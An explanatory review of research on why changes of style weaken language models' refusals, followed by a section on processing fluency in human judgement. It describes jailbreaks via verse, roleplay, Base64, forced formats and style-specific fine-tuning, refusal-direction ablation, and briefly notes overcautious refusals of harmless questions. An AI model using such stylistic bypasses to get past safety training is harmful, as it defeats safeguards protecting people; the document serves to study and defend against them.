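Xiao and colleagues also looked for the cause in training data. They could do this with the OLMo models because the instruction data, the examples used to teach the models to follow requests, is public. Style phrases that raised compliance shared more word pairs with this data than those in requests that still failed. So phrases that are common in training may make a model more likely to comply.

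This is only a correlation, and common phrases may be the ones that turn a fragment into a clear request. The count also doesn't separate training examples that helped the user from examples that refused, and a phrase could be common in both. To test whether training in a style makes a model less safe, the researchers had to change the training themselves.

### Training a model to answer in one style

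Xiao and colleagues took 1,000 harmless instructions and had GPT-4o answer them in different styles, including lists and poems. They removed answers about safety, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on one style at a time. They tested each resulting model on the 2,134 harmful requests, rewriting every request to ask for each style in turn.

The attack success rate rose in every combination of training and test style, and it rose most when the two matched. Training on lists raised the rate in other styles more than any other training did. Training on a mixture of styles raised it least overall, and replacing some of the list or poem examples with plain ones greatly reduced the increase.

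A larger version of the experiment used 10,000 examples per style and three models. It also measured skill as how often a judge preferred a model's answers to GPT-4o's on harmless instructions in the trained style, adjusted for length. The table shows the change in ASR in the trained style, with the change in skill in brackets, both in percentage points.

| Style | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
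|---|---|---|---|
| List | +26.9 (+1.6) | +28.0 (+8.6) | +7.5 (+1.4) |
| Poem | +29.1 (+11.4) | +39.4 (+16.8) | +28.2 (+10.9) |
| News story | +39.7 (+12.4) | +34.2 (+7.5) | +1.6 (+2.9) |
| Legal document | +70.5 (+29.1) | +56.7 (+19.7) | +43.7 (+3.1) |
| Shakespearean English | −6.0 (+12.2) | +13.2 (+2.1) | +16.0 (+2.2) |
| Code | +11.4 (+7.5) | +36.0 (+2.0) | +2.9 (+4.8) |

At first sight, this looks like good evidence for the skill hypothesis. Skill rose in all 18 cases and the ASR rose in 17, and larger gains in skill tended to come with larger rises in ASR (a correlation of about 0.65).

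But there are large exceptions. Qwen2.5 3B became much better at Shakespearean English and slightly safer in it. Gemma 3 12B barely improved at legal documents, yet its ASR there rose by 44 points. The researchers also trained a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on legal documents. Its skill rose by 28 points but its ASR by only 1.3, though its ASR may already have been too high to rise much.

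### Is the damage specific to the style?

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals whatever the style. Xiao and colleagues found that even training on mixed styles raised the attack success rate. The question is how much more refusals weaken in the trained style.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the answer depends on the style. After training on 10,000 news stories, its ASR rose by 34 points on requests for news stories but by only 0.8 points on the original requests. After training on legal documents, its ASR rose by 57 points on requests for legal documents and by 52 points on the original requests. The model had become unsafe on nearly all kinds of request, so the legal result is weak evidence about the effect of style. With only 1,000 legal examples, the rise was largest for legal requests, so the amount of training may affect how much safety declines on other kinds of request.

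Another control tested whether the model had merely learned to comply with a particular phrase. After the model was trained on list requests with one standard opening, the ASR also rose for list requests worded differently. It rose much less for requests that shared part of the opening but didn't ask for a list. The model had apparently learned to comply with list requests in general.

These controls support the prediction that training in a style weakens refusals in that style. They don't show that skill is the reason, because each training set taught the model both how to write in the style and that requests for the style always receive help.

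### Models trained on drunken text

*In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities* (Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere, 2026), a study from UNSW Sydney, suggests that a training style doesn't have to be polished, or even useful, to weaken a model's safety behaviour. The researchers collected about 57,000 messages from a Reddit forum about being drunk and from Texts From Last Night, a website of messages that people sent while drinking, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4 on them.

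The training made the open models much better at predicting drunken text. On messages held back from training, perplexity fell from 43 to 15 for Llama 2, from 52 to 22 for Llama 3.1 and from 41 to 17 for Mistral.

The researchers then gave the models the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. After the fine-tuning, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 41% of them, Llama 2 to 51%, Llama 3.1 to 63% and Mistral to 74%. The judge model used a fairly loose definition of harmful, counting any answer that gave some related information.

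The paper's tables don't include the rate for the same models before training. Atil and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to only 6% of plain English requests from HarmBench. Their requests and judge were different, but a rise from near 6% to 63% would be very large.

Shetty and colleagues changed the training data to test two possible reasons why the messages made the model less safe. In one version they removed the toxic messages, which made up about a fifth of the total. In the other they used ordinary dialogue with added typing errors. The table shows the resulting ASRs.

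| Model | Drunken messages | Toxic messages removed | Ordinary dialogue with typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51% | 58% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 60% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 81% | 85% |

Removing the toxic messages didn't reduce the harm, so toxicity is probably not the main cause. The researchers also conclude that surface features such as typos don't explain the harm, because the dialogue with typos had a different effect from the drunken text.

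That conclusion is too strong. The dialogue with typos produced an average ASR of 58%, against 63% for the drunken messages, and on Mistral its ASR was higher. With 100 requests per condition, differences of 11 to 13 points could be due to chance. There is also no comparison with ordinary dialogue without typos. If that also produced an ASR near 60%, neither drunkenness nor clumsiness would explain much of the result.

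Further training also did not make the models less safe as they grew more familiar with the style. With more passes through the data, perplexity kept falling, while the attack success rate mostly stayed level or dropped slightly.

The harmful requests were in plain English, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models became especially unsafe when users wrote drunkenly. The simplest explanation is that training on tens of thousands of messages with few or no refusals weakened their safety behaviour in general. Still, the study makes it unlikely that training has to make a model's writing more polished before it can weaken safety.

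Press coverage also reported that the models became worse at keeping secrets. According to Markovic (2026), *“Drunk” AI is terrible at keeping secrets*, GPT-4 judged it acceptable to reveal a secret in 6% of test stories originally, 54% when told to act drunk and 75% after fine-tuning. The training didn't have this effect consistently. Mistral stayed at 10% on the same measure after fine-tuning, and on a separate measure of disclosure, GPT-4 leaked private information in every story even before any change.

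### Can a model keep the skill and regain the safety?

The best evidence on skill comes from SafeStyle, a defence that Xiao and colleagues propose. They repeated the training on 10,000 harmless examples in one style, but added 50 examples of refusing harmful requests in that style. They also tried refusals in a variety of styles. If skill itself weakens refusal, a model that gains the same skill should lose about as much safety as one trained without the added refusals.

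The table averages the results over the three models and six styles.

| Refusals added to the training data | Change in ASR in the trained style | Change in skill |
|---|---|---|
| None | +26.6 points | +8.7 points |
| Refusals in various styles | +6.6 points | +8.4 points |
| 50 refusals in the matching style | −9.5 points | +8.2 points |

The models gained almost the same skill in all three conditions, but their safety changed by very different amounts. With matching refusals, the attack success rate (ASR) ended below its original level in all 18 cases. The contrast was sharpest for Qwen2.5 3B on legal documents, where skill rose by about 29 points with or without the refusals, but the ASR rose by 70.5 points without them and fell by 6.4 points with them.

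Much of the average improvement comes from large falls in ASR in Shakespearean English. Qwen2.5 3B's ASR in that style fell by 50.5 points, so the model had been giving harmful answers to more than half of these requests before any of this training. Excluding this style, ASR still falls by an average of 5 points with matching refusals.

Matching the style of the refusals to the training data mattered more for poems than for lists. When Llama 3.1 8B trained on lists, refusals in various styles worked almost as well as refusals of list requests. When it trained on poems, its ASR still rose by 16.6 points with the varied refusals, but fell by 1.5 points with refusals of poem requests. A model seems to generalise its refusals to lists more easily than to verse, which would make sense if it had already seen many refused list requests.

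The difference was also small when the harmless training data covered many styles, as in the public instruction set Dolly-15K. Training on Dolly-15K without refusals raised the three models' ASR on the original harmful requests by 30 to 42 points. Adding either kind of refusal brought it back to slightly below its starting level. Matching therefore seems most useful when a developer trains a model heavily in one unusual style.

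The balance between helpful and refusing examples explains these results better than skill does. Fifty refusals are 0.5% of the training examples, far too few to make a model noticeably worse at writing legal documents or poems. But the model can learn from them that some requests for legal documents or poems should be refused, which it can't learn from the other 10,000 examples. The balance also helps explain why training on mixed styles did less damage, because no single style became as strongly associated with helping.

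*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2026) found that safety weakened more when the new training data closely resembled the data from the original safety training. The number of helpful and refusing examples can't explain this by itself. The finding fits a broader version of the explanation, in which harmless examples do the most damage when they resemble cases the model had learned to refuse. This version still concerns what the examples teach the model about refusing, and it requires no gain in skill.

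Skill may still have a small effect of its own. The three main models in the SafeStyle experiments were fairly small and date from 2024 and 2025. The experiments also concern the style of the answer, so they may not apply fully to requests written as verse or scholarship.

None of these experiments increased skill without also changing what the model learned about when to help. A cleaner test would train one model on poems that answer no request and another on the same amount of plain prose. After checking that only the first had become better at harmless verse, researchers would count how often each model refused harmful requests in verse. If both refused equally often, greater skill would have made no difference.

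## Why does a change of style change the answer?

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations that studies of style still rely on: mismatched generalization (gaps in what safety training covered) and competing objectives (a conflict between refusing and another trained goal).

Later experiments give some support to both explanations. When a user writes in an unusual style, the best-documented cause of a changed answer is that the request no longer contains words that models tend to refuse, which Wei and colleagues count as a form of mismatched generalization. Competing objectives probably also matter when the user asks for an answer in an unusual style. A model's skill with the style seems to matter mostly because the model needs it to produce a harmful answer.

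### How safety training can fail

Pretraining covers a far wider range of text than safety training does, so a model can learn to read a code, a dialect or a verse form without ever seeing a refusal in it. The clearest example in *Jailbroken* is Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits. Large models probably learn it from web data, while safety training is unlikely to include many requests written in it. A model may therefore follow a Base64 instruction as it would any other.

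Another cause is competing objectives, where a request brings the aims of a model's training into conflict. Suppose a user asks for harmful information in the form of a limerick. Training discourages the model from refusing a harmless instruction about format, so it begins a limerick. Once it has written "There once was a baker from Leeds", a formal apology is a very unlikely next line, so its training to predict likely text also works against refusal.

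Wei and colleagues tested both ideas in spring 2023 on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests based on the developers' own safety tests. They labelled the answers by hand and put unclear ones in a separate category, so misunderstanding a request didn't count as refusing it. With the plain requests, GPT-4 gave one harmful answer and Claude gave none. Restricting the style of the answer raised this to 7 for GPT-4 and 8 for Claude, and Base64 raised it to 11 and 12. With the strongest combination of methods, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 30 of the 32 requests.

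The controls are more informative than these totals. GPT-4 gave eight harmful answers under one set of rules about the wording of the answer, and none under a reversed version of the same rules. So neither the extra length nor the mere presence of rules can explain the effect. Most studies of verse can't rule out such alternative explanations.

The explanations are harder to confirm. OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't published their safety training data, so nobody outside the companies could check how many Base64 requests it contained. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is therefore indirect.

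### Styles in the request and styles in the answer

Mismatched generalization applies most naturally when the user writes in a particular style, and competing objectives when the user demands one in the answer. Wei and colleagues place style rules for the answer under competing objectives because a model's usual professional refusal would break those rules, but they also list unusual output formats under mismatched generalization. Both can apply to the same request, because safety training may include very few refusals written as sonnets or data files. Instruction-following alone is unlikely to explain why the answer changes, since Xiao and colleagues found that asking for a list had far less effect than asking for Shakespearean English.

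*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* divided roleplay prompts into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions about the task and the output, then tested every combination on four open models. Adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised harmful compliance by 53.7 points on average, while adding a persona to the other two parts raised it by only 12.4. The harmful request was always stated openly, so hidden meaning can't explain these increases. The required output seems to have mattered more than the persona, which supports explanations based on competing objectives or an added task. However, the closing instructions combined several elements, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of demanding a particular form.

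Requiring a particular answer format can reduce refusals even when the format involves no literary style or writing skill. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that models refuse multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge less often when they must answer with a single letter, which leaves no room for a written refusal.

There is also some evidence of a conflict inside the model. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) identified one set of attention heads (small components that draw information from earlier words) that promotes continuing a text and another that promotes safety. Strengthening or weakening these heads moved the model between refusing and continuing. This resembles competing objectives, although the study examined a different kind of jailbreak, not a change of style.

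Both explanations may apply to the poetry experiments. According to Sorokoletova and colleagues, the machine-made poems were also meant to specify something about the form of the answer.

### One request in three wordings

A harmless example helps to separate the explanations. Someone who has lost the key to their own house could ask for help in any of these ways:

- Plain: "How do I break into my own house? I've lost my key."
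- Technical: "What are the non-destructive options for a cylinder lock when the owner has no key?"
- Figurative: "My front door has forgotten me. How do I win back its trust?"

Suppose an overcautious model refuses the plain question but answers the other two. For each explanation, the table shows why this would happen and a way to test it.

| Explanation | Why the answer changed | A possible test |
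|---|---|---|
| Missing trigger words | "Break into" has gone | Ask the plain question with "get into" instead |
| Mismatched generalization | Safety training covered plain questions about break-ins, but few in these styles | Train the model on a few refusals in each style |
| Hidden meaning | The model hasn't worked out that the question is about a lock | Ask the model what the user wants |
| Added task | The figurative question is also a riddle | Set a similar riddle in plain language |
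| Competing objectives | No conflict yet, because the user hasn't asked for a particular form | Ask the plain question again, but request a limerick |

The explanations overlap, since removing a trigger word is one way to move a request outside what safety training covered. They also may not apply equally to both rewordings. Hidden meaning might explain why the model answered the figurative question, but it hardly explains why it answered the technical one, which mentions the lock and the missing key.

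If skill in a style itself made the model less likely to refuse, the model should refuse least often in the style it handles best, even when all three questions contain "break into" and are equally clear.

### Taking poems apart

Bisconti and colleagues suggested after their first poetry study that refusals depend on features of ordinary prose and too little on the intent behind a request. They left open which features of a poem make the difference. Sorokoletova and colleagues tried to find out by changing poems one poetic device at a time.

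The researchers took 30 pairs of prose and verse requests from the larger dataset and tested poetic devices one at a time, including alliteration, archaic words, inverted syntax, rhyme, metre, stanza form and imagery. They removed each device from poems that had drawn unsafe answers and added it to prose that had drawn safe ones, then checked whether Qwen3-14B's answer switched between safe and unsafe.

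On average, changing one stylistic device altered the outcome in about 16% of cases, in both directions. Removing rhyme made the answers to 5 of the 30 poems safe, and adding rhyme made the answers to 7 of the 30 prose requests unsafe. The researchers concluded that all seven of those unsafe answers resulted from changes in wording, not from rhyme itself, because they had replaced words that typically trigger refusals to make the lines rhyme.

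They then tested vocabulary directly. In one version, they moved the explicit harmful terms from the prose into the poems. In the other, they swapped fairly neutral terms. Only the explicit terms changed the outcome consistently. This is the best evidence so far that the poems have their effect because they omit explicit harmful terms.

The 16% average is only about five requests out of 30, so the true rate for a single device could easily be anywhere from 7% to 34%. The pairs also seem to be ones in which the poem had worked and the prose had not. If the researchers chose them for that reason, some were probably borderline, and almost any edit would reverse the result for a few of them. A comparison with random edits of the same size would show how many.

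Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks in verse work because stylistic irregularities accumulate and explicit vocabulary disappears. The evidence for accumulation is the weaker of the two and comes largely from worked examples. In one, a poem still drew a harmful answer after losing several of its metrical devices, and drew a safe one only when almost nothing poetic remained. By then the poem had also lost its metaphors, so the example can't show whether the irregular style or the veiled wording had been responsible for the harmful answers. In another version of the same poem, adding or removing purely figurative language made no difference.

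### How much depends on single words?

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured the effect of vocabulary without verse and on a larger scale. They tested eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters: Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 4 E2B, Phi-4-mini and five sizes of Qwen3.5. They counted explicit refusals separately from harmful content and sampled at least ten answers per prompt, which avoids two of the poetry studies' main weaknesses.

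The table shows how refusal rates changed after several one-word edits, as a range across the eight models.

| Edit | Type of request | Change in refusal, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Add an unrelated word associated with harm at the end | Harmful, often answered before | +10 to +49 |
| Replace an influential word with a synonym | Harmless, refused before | −3 to −28 |
| Replace a word that has little influence | Harmless, refused before | 2 or less either way |
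| Replace an influential word with a synonym | Harmful, refused before | −8 to −23 |
| The same, where two judge models agree that the meaning stayed the same | Harmful, refused before | −1 to −10 |

The last two rows matter most for style. Much of the apparently large effect of synonyms on harmful requests disappears when only faithful synonyms count. Two judge models judged 58% and 71% of these replacements to be asking for the same thing. For about a quarter of the harmful prompts, the researchers' method found no substitute that kept the meaning without also suggesting harm. It is evidently difficult to change a word while leaving a harmful request intact, and the same problem must affect any poem that replaces many words at once.

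Even so, a faithful synonym lowered refusals somewhat, so part of a model's caution depends on wording. The answers hardly became more harmful, with harmfulness rising by at most 0.04 on average.

When Zhang and colleagues added sexual terms, slurs and similar words to harmless prompts, Qwen3.5-4B refused far more often. In almost 99% of its refusals, it treated the added word as part of the request, so it may have been refusing what it interpreted as a different and worse question, not just reacting to the vocabulary.

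Words that name a register, such as "poetic" and "whimsical", were at the other end of the scale. On Qwen3.5-4B, adding one of ten such words lowered refusals by an average of 19 points on harmful requests and 30 points on harmless ones, compared with neutral words. The model usually took the word as an instruction and answered in that register. The result is therefore evidence about the effect of demanding a style, and it is consistent with competing objectives. The drop in refusals doesn't measure how dangerous the answers were.

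The researchers had also hand-picked 24 words they expected to reassure the model, including educational, professional and fictional terms and claims of authorization. None of these groups clearly lowered refusals. If skill in a register were enough to lower them, words suggesting educational or professional writing should have worked at least as well as "whimsical", since models produce that kind of prose constantly. But the comparison is rough, because some of those words describe a purpose or setting more than a style.

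The study doesn't show where the models' sensitivity to words comes from. The researchers suspect safety training, but they didn't compare models before and after it. The ranking of words also varied between models, although 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight.

### What attention patterns reveal

A model might answer a harmful request written as a poem because it doesn't recognise the text as a poem and misreads it. Sorokoletova and colleagues tested this possibility by looking at attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier word contributes when a model produces the next one.

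They recorded Qwen3-14B's attention while it wrote the first 50 tokens of its answers to about 2,400 requests, half in prose and half in verse. They averaged each recording into 72 numbers, one for each combination of six types of prompt text (such as figurative language, harmful content and punctuation), four groups of layers and three stages of the answer. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict something from a model's internal activity.

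One probe distinguished verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Others predicted whether an answer would be unsafe with about 67% accuracy for prose and 66% for verse. Guessing would have scored 50% for prose, where the researchers balanced safe and unsafe answers, and about 53% for verse. More complex classifiers did no better at predicting safety.

The first result makes it unlikely that verse weakens safety behaviour because the model fails to recognise the format. But verse is easy to tell from prose, and punctuation was the probe's most useful clue, so the probe may have detected little more than layout. It doesn't measure the model's skill or how well the model understands a poem.

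The weaker result is harder to interpret. The researchers take it to mean that the model processes literary form largely separately from whatever determines safety. However, the recordings were made during the answer, when the model had often already begun to refuse or to help. A person could usually tell which from the first 50 tokens, but the 72 numbers didn't show it, so averaging probably discarded much of the relevant information.

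The explanation may also lie outside attention. Zhang and colleagues traced how a harmful word shifts Qwen3.5-4B internally towards refusal. Direct attention to the word accounted for 1% of the shift, while the layers that process each position separately accounted for 73%. The model is smaller, and the change is simpler than turning a request into verse, but the finding fits the weak result for safety.

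The researchers acknowledge other limits. The study covers one model with 14 billion parameters, with its reasoning mode off, and doesn't examine anything that happens after attention. A model that reasons before answering might first restate a poem in plain words, which could bring the trigger words back.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

Other researchers have looked for refusal in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each position in a text. The starting point is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues. They averaged the hidden states for a set $H$ of harmful requests and a set $B$ of harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

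$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x).$$

The result, $r$, is a direction in the space of hidden states. Removing the component along $r$ from a model's hidden states largely stopped the model from refusing the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. This showed that the direction has a causal effect on refusal.

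Ifebi and colleagues summarise research from 2025 that found families of directions that can control refusal, rather than a single one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety and refusing because the request is unclear. But pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect, making it refuse more harmful requests and also more harmless ones.

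The most important finding for the question of style is that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared hidden states at two points in a prompt. At the last token of the user's request, the states clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it. At the last token before the answer, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

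To check that the harmfulness and refusal directions represent different things, the researchers added a question to harmless requests asking whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the model along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from no to yes, while pushing it along the refusal direction usually left the answer at no. In the comments on a LessWrong post also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "no" isn't the same as declining to answer. Zhao agreed that the refusal direction may have a shallower effect, making the model more likely to produce its usual refusal wording.

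A model could therefore represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* found this pattern in stylised requests. The researchers paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then measured how much of the difference between the model's internal representations of the two remained in roleplay. A score of 1 means the difference is as strong as in the plain versions, and 0 means it is gone.

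In three models, when roleplay turned a refusal into an answer, the signal's score fell from 0.75–0.80 at the request to 0.09–0.14 just before the answer. When the model still refused, the score also fell sharply, but only to 0.26–0.30.

Restoring the lost signal brought refusals back, in some settings for every request. This is good evidence that the signal plays a causal role, although the researchers built and tested the repair on the same requests. A related edit, tested on requests not used to build it, also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and 87.4 points in Gemma 2 9B. Such edits may make a model refuse more requests of every kind instead of restoring its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

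### Do all styles work the same way?

Findings about roleplay may not apply to verse. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals in three kinds of successful jailbreak. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 7B showed similar patterns.

| Kind of jailbreak | Harmfulness signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
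|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Reworded request | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Request disguised as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The persona result agrees with the roleplay study. The other two results look more like cases of hidden meaning, because the model showed little sign of detecting harm until it had begun to answer. According to Chua and colleagues, that signal came too late to change the response.

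When requests were reworded, the refusal signal was present but the model still answered, so a strong signal along this direction evidently doesn't guarantee a refusal. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) found that several kinds of jailbreak weakened refusal directions in Llama 3 8B by different amounts, from 10% to 58%.

An openly worded ballad might work like roleplay, where the model detects the harm but doesn't refuse. A poem that replaces every explicit term with a metaphor might work more like the request disguised as code. Sorokoletova and colleagues leave it to future work to look for a direction that represents poetic style and to test whether weakening it restores refusals. It would be just as useful to measure the harmfulness and refusal signals on open and veiled versions of the same poems, because this would show whether the model failed to detect the harm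 or detected it and answered anyway.

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason not to assume that different jailbreaks share a mechanism. The researchers applied 35 jailbreak methods to 300 harmful requests and tested five open models. They trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed from the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt. On methods included in the training data, the probes' accuracy was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two. When the researchers left one method out of training and tested the probe on it, average accuracy was typically under 70%, and often worse than guessing. Ministral 8B was an exception, with better results on unfamiliar methods.

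Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt. Part of the result could have a simpler explanation. Some methods worked far more often than others (on Ministral, the median success rate was 26% and the highest was over 90%), so a probe could predict success well just by identifying the method. That wouldn't help with a new method, even one that worked in the same way. But this can't explain the whole result, because using the probes to alter the models' hidden states changed how often the models gave harmful answers.

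A finding about one kind of jailbreak is weak evidence about another, so the studies of roleplay and code provide only possible explanations of what happens inside a model when it reads a harmful poem.

### Where skill comes in

The Base64 results in *Jailbroken* show that mismatched generalization requires skill with the encoding, but that this skill doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read the 32 encoded requests, so it gave 29 unclear answers and only one harmful one. GPT-4 could read them, and it gave 11 harmful answers and refused the other 21 requests.

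Wei and colleagues argue that larger models may become more vulnerable in this way, because safety training has to cover each new ability. The SafeStyle experiments suggest that refusals in the right style can close the gap between ability and safety training without reducing skill.

Missing trigger words require even less skill, because the model only has to know that two words mean roughly the same thing. When the meaning is hidden, more skill could make a model safer, since a more skilled model is more likely to see what a metaphor refers to before it starts to answer. A weak model may miss a request's purpose but also fail to give useful help. The risk may be greatest for models in between, which understand enough to produce the content but don't recognise the harm in time.

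Fluency is more likely to matter when a model's training to follow instructions competes with its training to refuse harmful requests. A model that is better at following instructions about form may keep to the form more strictly, even when it should refuse. But this too depends on training. In 2023, Claude v1.3 resisted every roleplay jailbreak that Wei and colleagues tried, including some that worked on more than half of the requests to GPT-4. The researchers cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful roleplay. Under the same roleplay prompts, it also refused a harmless question about a unicorn, so the training seems to have taught it to refuse because of the roleplay format as well as harmful content.

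## How does ease of processing affect human judgement?

People tend to judge information more favourably when it is easy to take in, but the evidence is much stronger for some judgements than for others. Repeating a claim reliably makes it seem a little truer. The evidence is much weaker that clear print makes a claim more believable, or that easy reading makes people less cautious or more forgiving of wrongdoing.

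Familiar or polished text often produces this feeling of ease, or processing fluency, in a human reader, but the feeling is distinct from the text's familiarity or polish and from a model's skill.

### Ease as information

People can feel this ease when they remember something as well as when they read it. Unkelbach and Greifeneder (2013) list repetition, clear print, rhyme and a coherent meaning among its many sources. In the standard review, *Uniting the Tribes of Fluency to Form a Metacognitive Nation* (2009), Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer argue that these very different sources affect judgement in much the same way. Every mental task takes some effort, so a feeling of ease or difficulty is always available as a cue.

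The main explanation is that people treat the feeling of ease or difficulty as information about whatever they are judging. *Side effects may include* describes a classic experiment by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, who asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions when they had been assertive. Those who recalled twelve had more evidence of their assertiveness, but they generally rated themselves as less assertive. Finding twelve examples is hard, and they seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that they weren't very assertive. According to *Relative Processing Fluency* (Wänke and Hansen, 2015), when recalling arguments feels easy, people's attitudes also reflect those arguments more closely.

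Relying on ease of processing is often reasonable. A reviewer of a recent study of repetition points out in the published *Peer Review File* (2026) that ease goes along with genuine signs of truth, such as coherence, agreement with what people already know, and acceptance by others. But people are bad at noticing where the ease comes from. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* summarises an experiment by Hyunjin Song and Schwarz in which people read instructions for an exercise in either a clear or an unclear font. Those who read the unclear font mistook the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the exercise itself, so they expected it to take more time and skill and were less willing to do it.

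This account also explains why the effect weakens when people can attribute the feeling to something else. A reader who realises that the difficulty comes from the font no longer has reason to think the exercise is hard. Schwarz and colleagues tested this by playing music and telling participants that it would affect their recall. Once participants could attribute the ease or difficulty of recall to the music, they stopped relying on that feeling to rate themselves, even though the music didn't affect recall.

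How people interpret ease also depends on what they have learned. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) taught participants to associate ease with falseness, which can reverse its usual effect on judgements of truth. The reversal was harder to teach when the ease came from repetition than when it came from a clearly visible text colour, and a reversal learned with colour did not carry over to repetition. The sources of ease may therefore be less interchangeable than Alter and Oppenheimer's review suggests.

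### Clear print and judgements of truth

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students judged the hard-to-read statements true at about the chance rate, and the easy-to-read ones significantly more often. Legibility seemed to make a claim more believable even without repetition.

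The effect was tiny, about 0.13 standard deviations. If the scores for easy and hard colours follow bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen score for an easy colour would be higher than one for a hard colour about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if colour made no difference.

Hansen and colleagues reported a larger effect in 2008, of about 0.51 standard deviations, when an easy-to-read statement unexpectedly followed several hard ones. But Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, tested the same idea in two online studies and found that neither the colour contrast nor an unexpected change in it affected how true people judged the statements to be. Participants did read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast had made reading easier as intended. After pooling their results with the published ones, Aktepe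 and Heck concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

### Repetition and judgements of truth

The evidence that repetition affects judgement is far better. In a typical experiment, people first see a list of obscure claims, then rate the truth of a mixture of those claims and new ones. They tend to rate the repeated claims as truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

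*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. People rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). By the same calculation as before, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than one of a new statement about 60% of the time.

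That figure already includes a correction for small studies that report large effects. The correction was necessary because an earlier review had found that 96% of studies of the effect reported significant results, which suggests that some nonsignificant results went unpublished. Ye and colleagues had some concerns about the methods of 139 of the 182 studies, mostly because the researchers hadn't registered their plans in advance. The effects in those studies did not differ significantly from the effects in the rest.

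The effect depends strongly on what happens when people first encounter a statement. The table shows the average effect in standard deviations under several conditions. A negative number means people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones.

| At first exposure | Effect of repetition |
|---|---|
| People read or listen passively | 0.47 |
| People do an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting the statement is | 0.42 |
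| People judge whether the statement is true | 0.10 |
| Something indicates that the statement is true | 0.70 |
| Something indicates that the statement is false | −0.18 |

These averages come from different sets of studies, so other differences between the studies may explain part of the variation. Still, the gap between judging a statement's truth and doing an unrelated task remained after Ye and colleagues controlled for the other features they had recorded. A general warning that some statements may be false made no measurable difference, whether people received it at the start or just before the final ratings. Thinking about whether a particular claim is true seems to help more than knowing that some claims are false.

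Earlier experiments found the effect even in people who had the relevant knowledge and in people rewarded for accuracy. The effect is less consistent for extremely implausible statements, and it was smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for ordinary statements (0.41).

The illusory truth effect is robust, but that doesn't prove that ease of processing causes it. According to a rival explanation, the referential theory, repetition strengthens the links in memory between the ideas in a statement, which makes the statement seem more coherent. Both explanations may be partly right. Ye and colleagues found that repeating the gist of a statement in different words had at least as large an effect as repeating it exactly (0.63 against 0.36), although only 16 of the 366 results concerned gist and the difference could be chance. If exact wording matters so little, the effect is mainly evidence about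 repeated meaning and only weak evidence about an easy style.

The reviewer in the *Peer Review File* points out that repetition might just have a stronger effect on ease of reading than coloured text does. To compare the two fairly, researchers would have to adjust the colours and the number of repetitions until both made reading feel equally easy.

### Rhyme as reason

Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh tested whether rhyme makes a saying more convincing in *Birds of a Feather Flock Conjointly (?)* (2000). They replaced a word in rhyming sayings to remove the rhyme while keeping the meaning. For example, "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" became "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". Each participant rated only one version of a saying. On average, people judged the rhyming versions more accurate.

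When the researchers told participants to separate the poetic form of a saying from its content, the advantage of rhyme shrank significantly. The attribution account predicts this, because people who notice the rhyme can attribute the pleasing feeling to it. But the instruction may also have made participants think harder about the content, so the result doesn't show whether attribution or closer thought reduced the effect.

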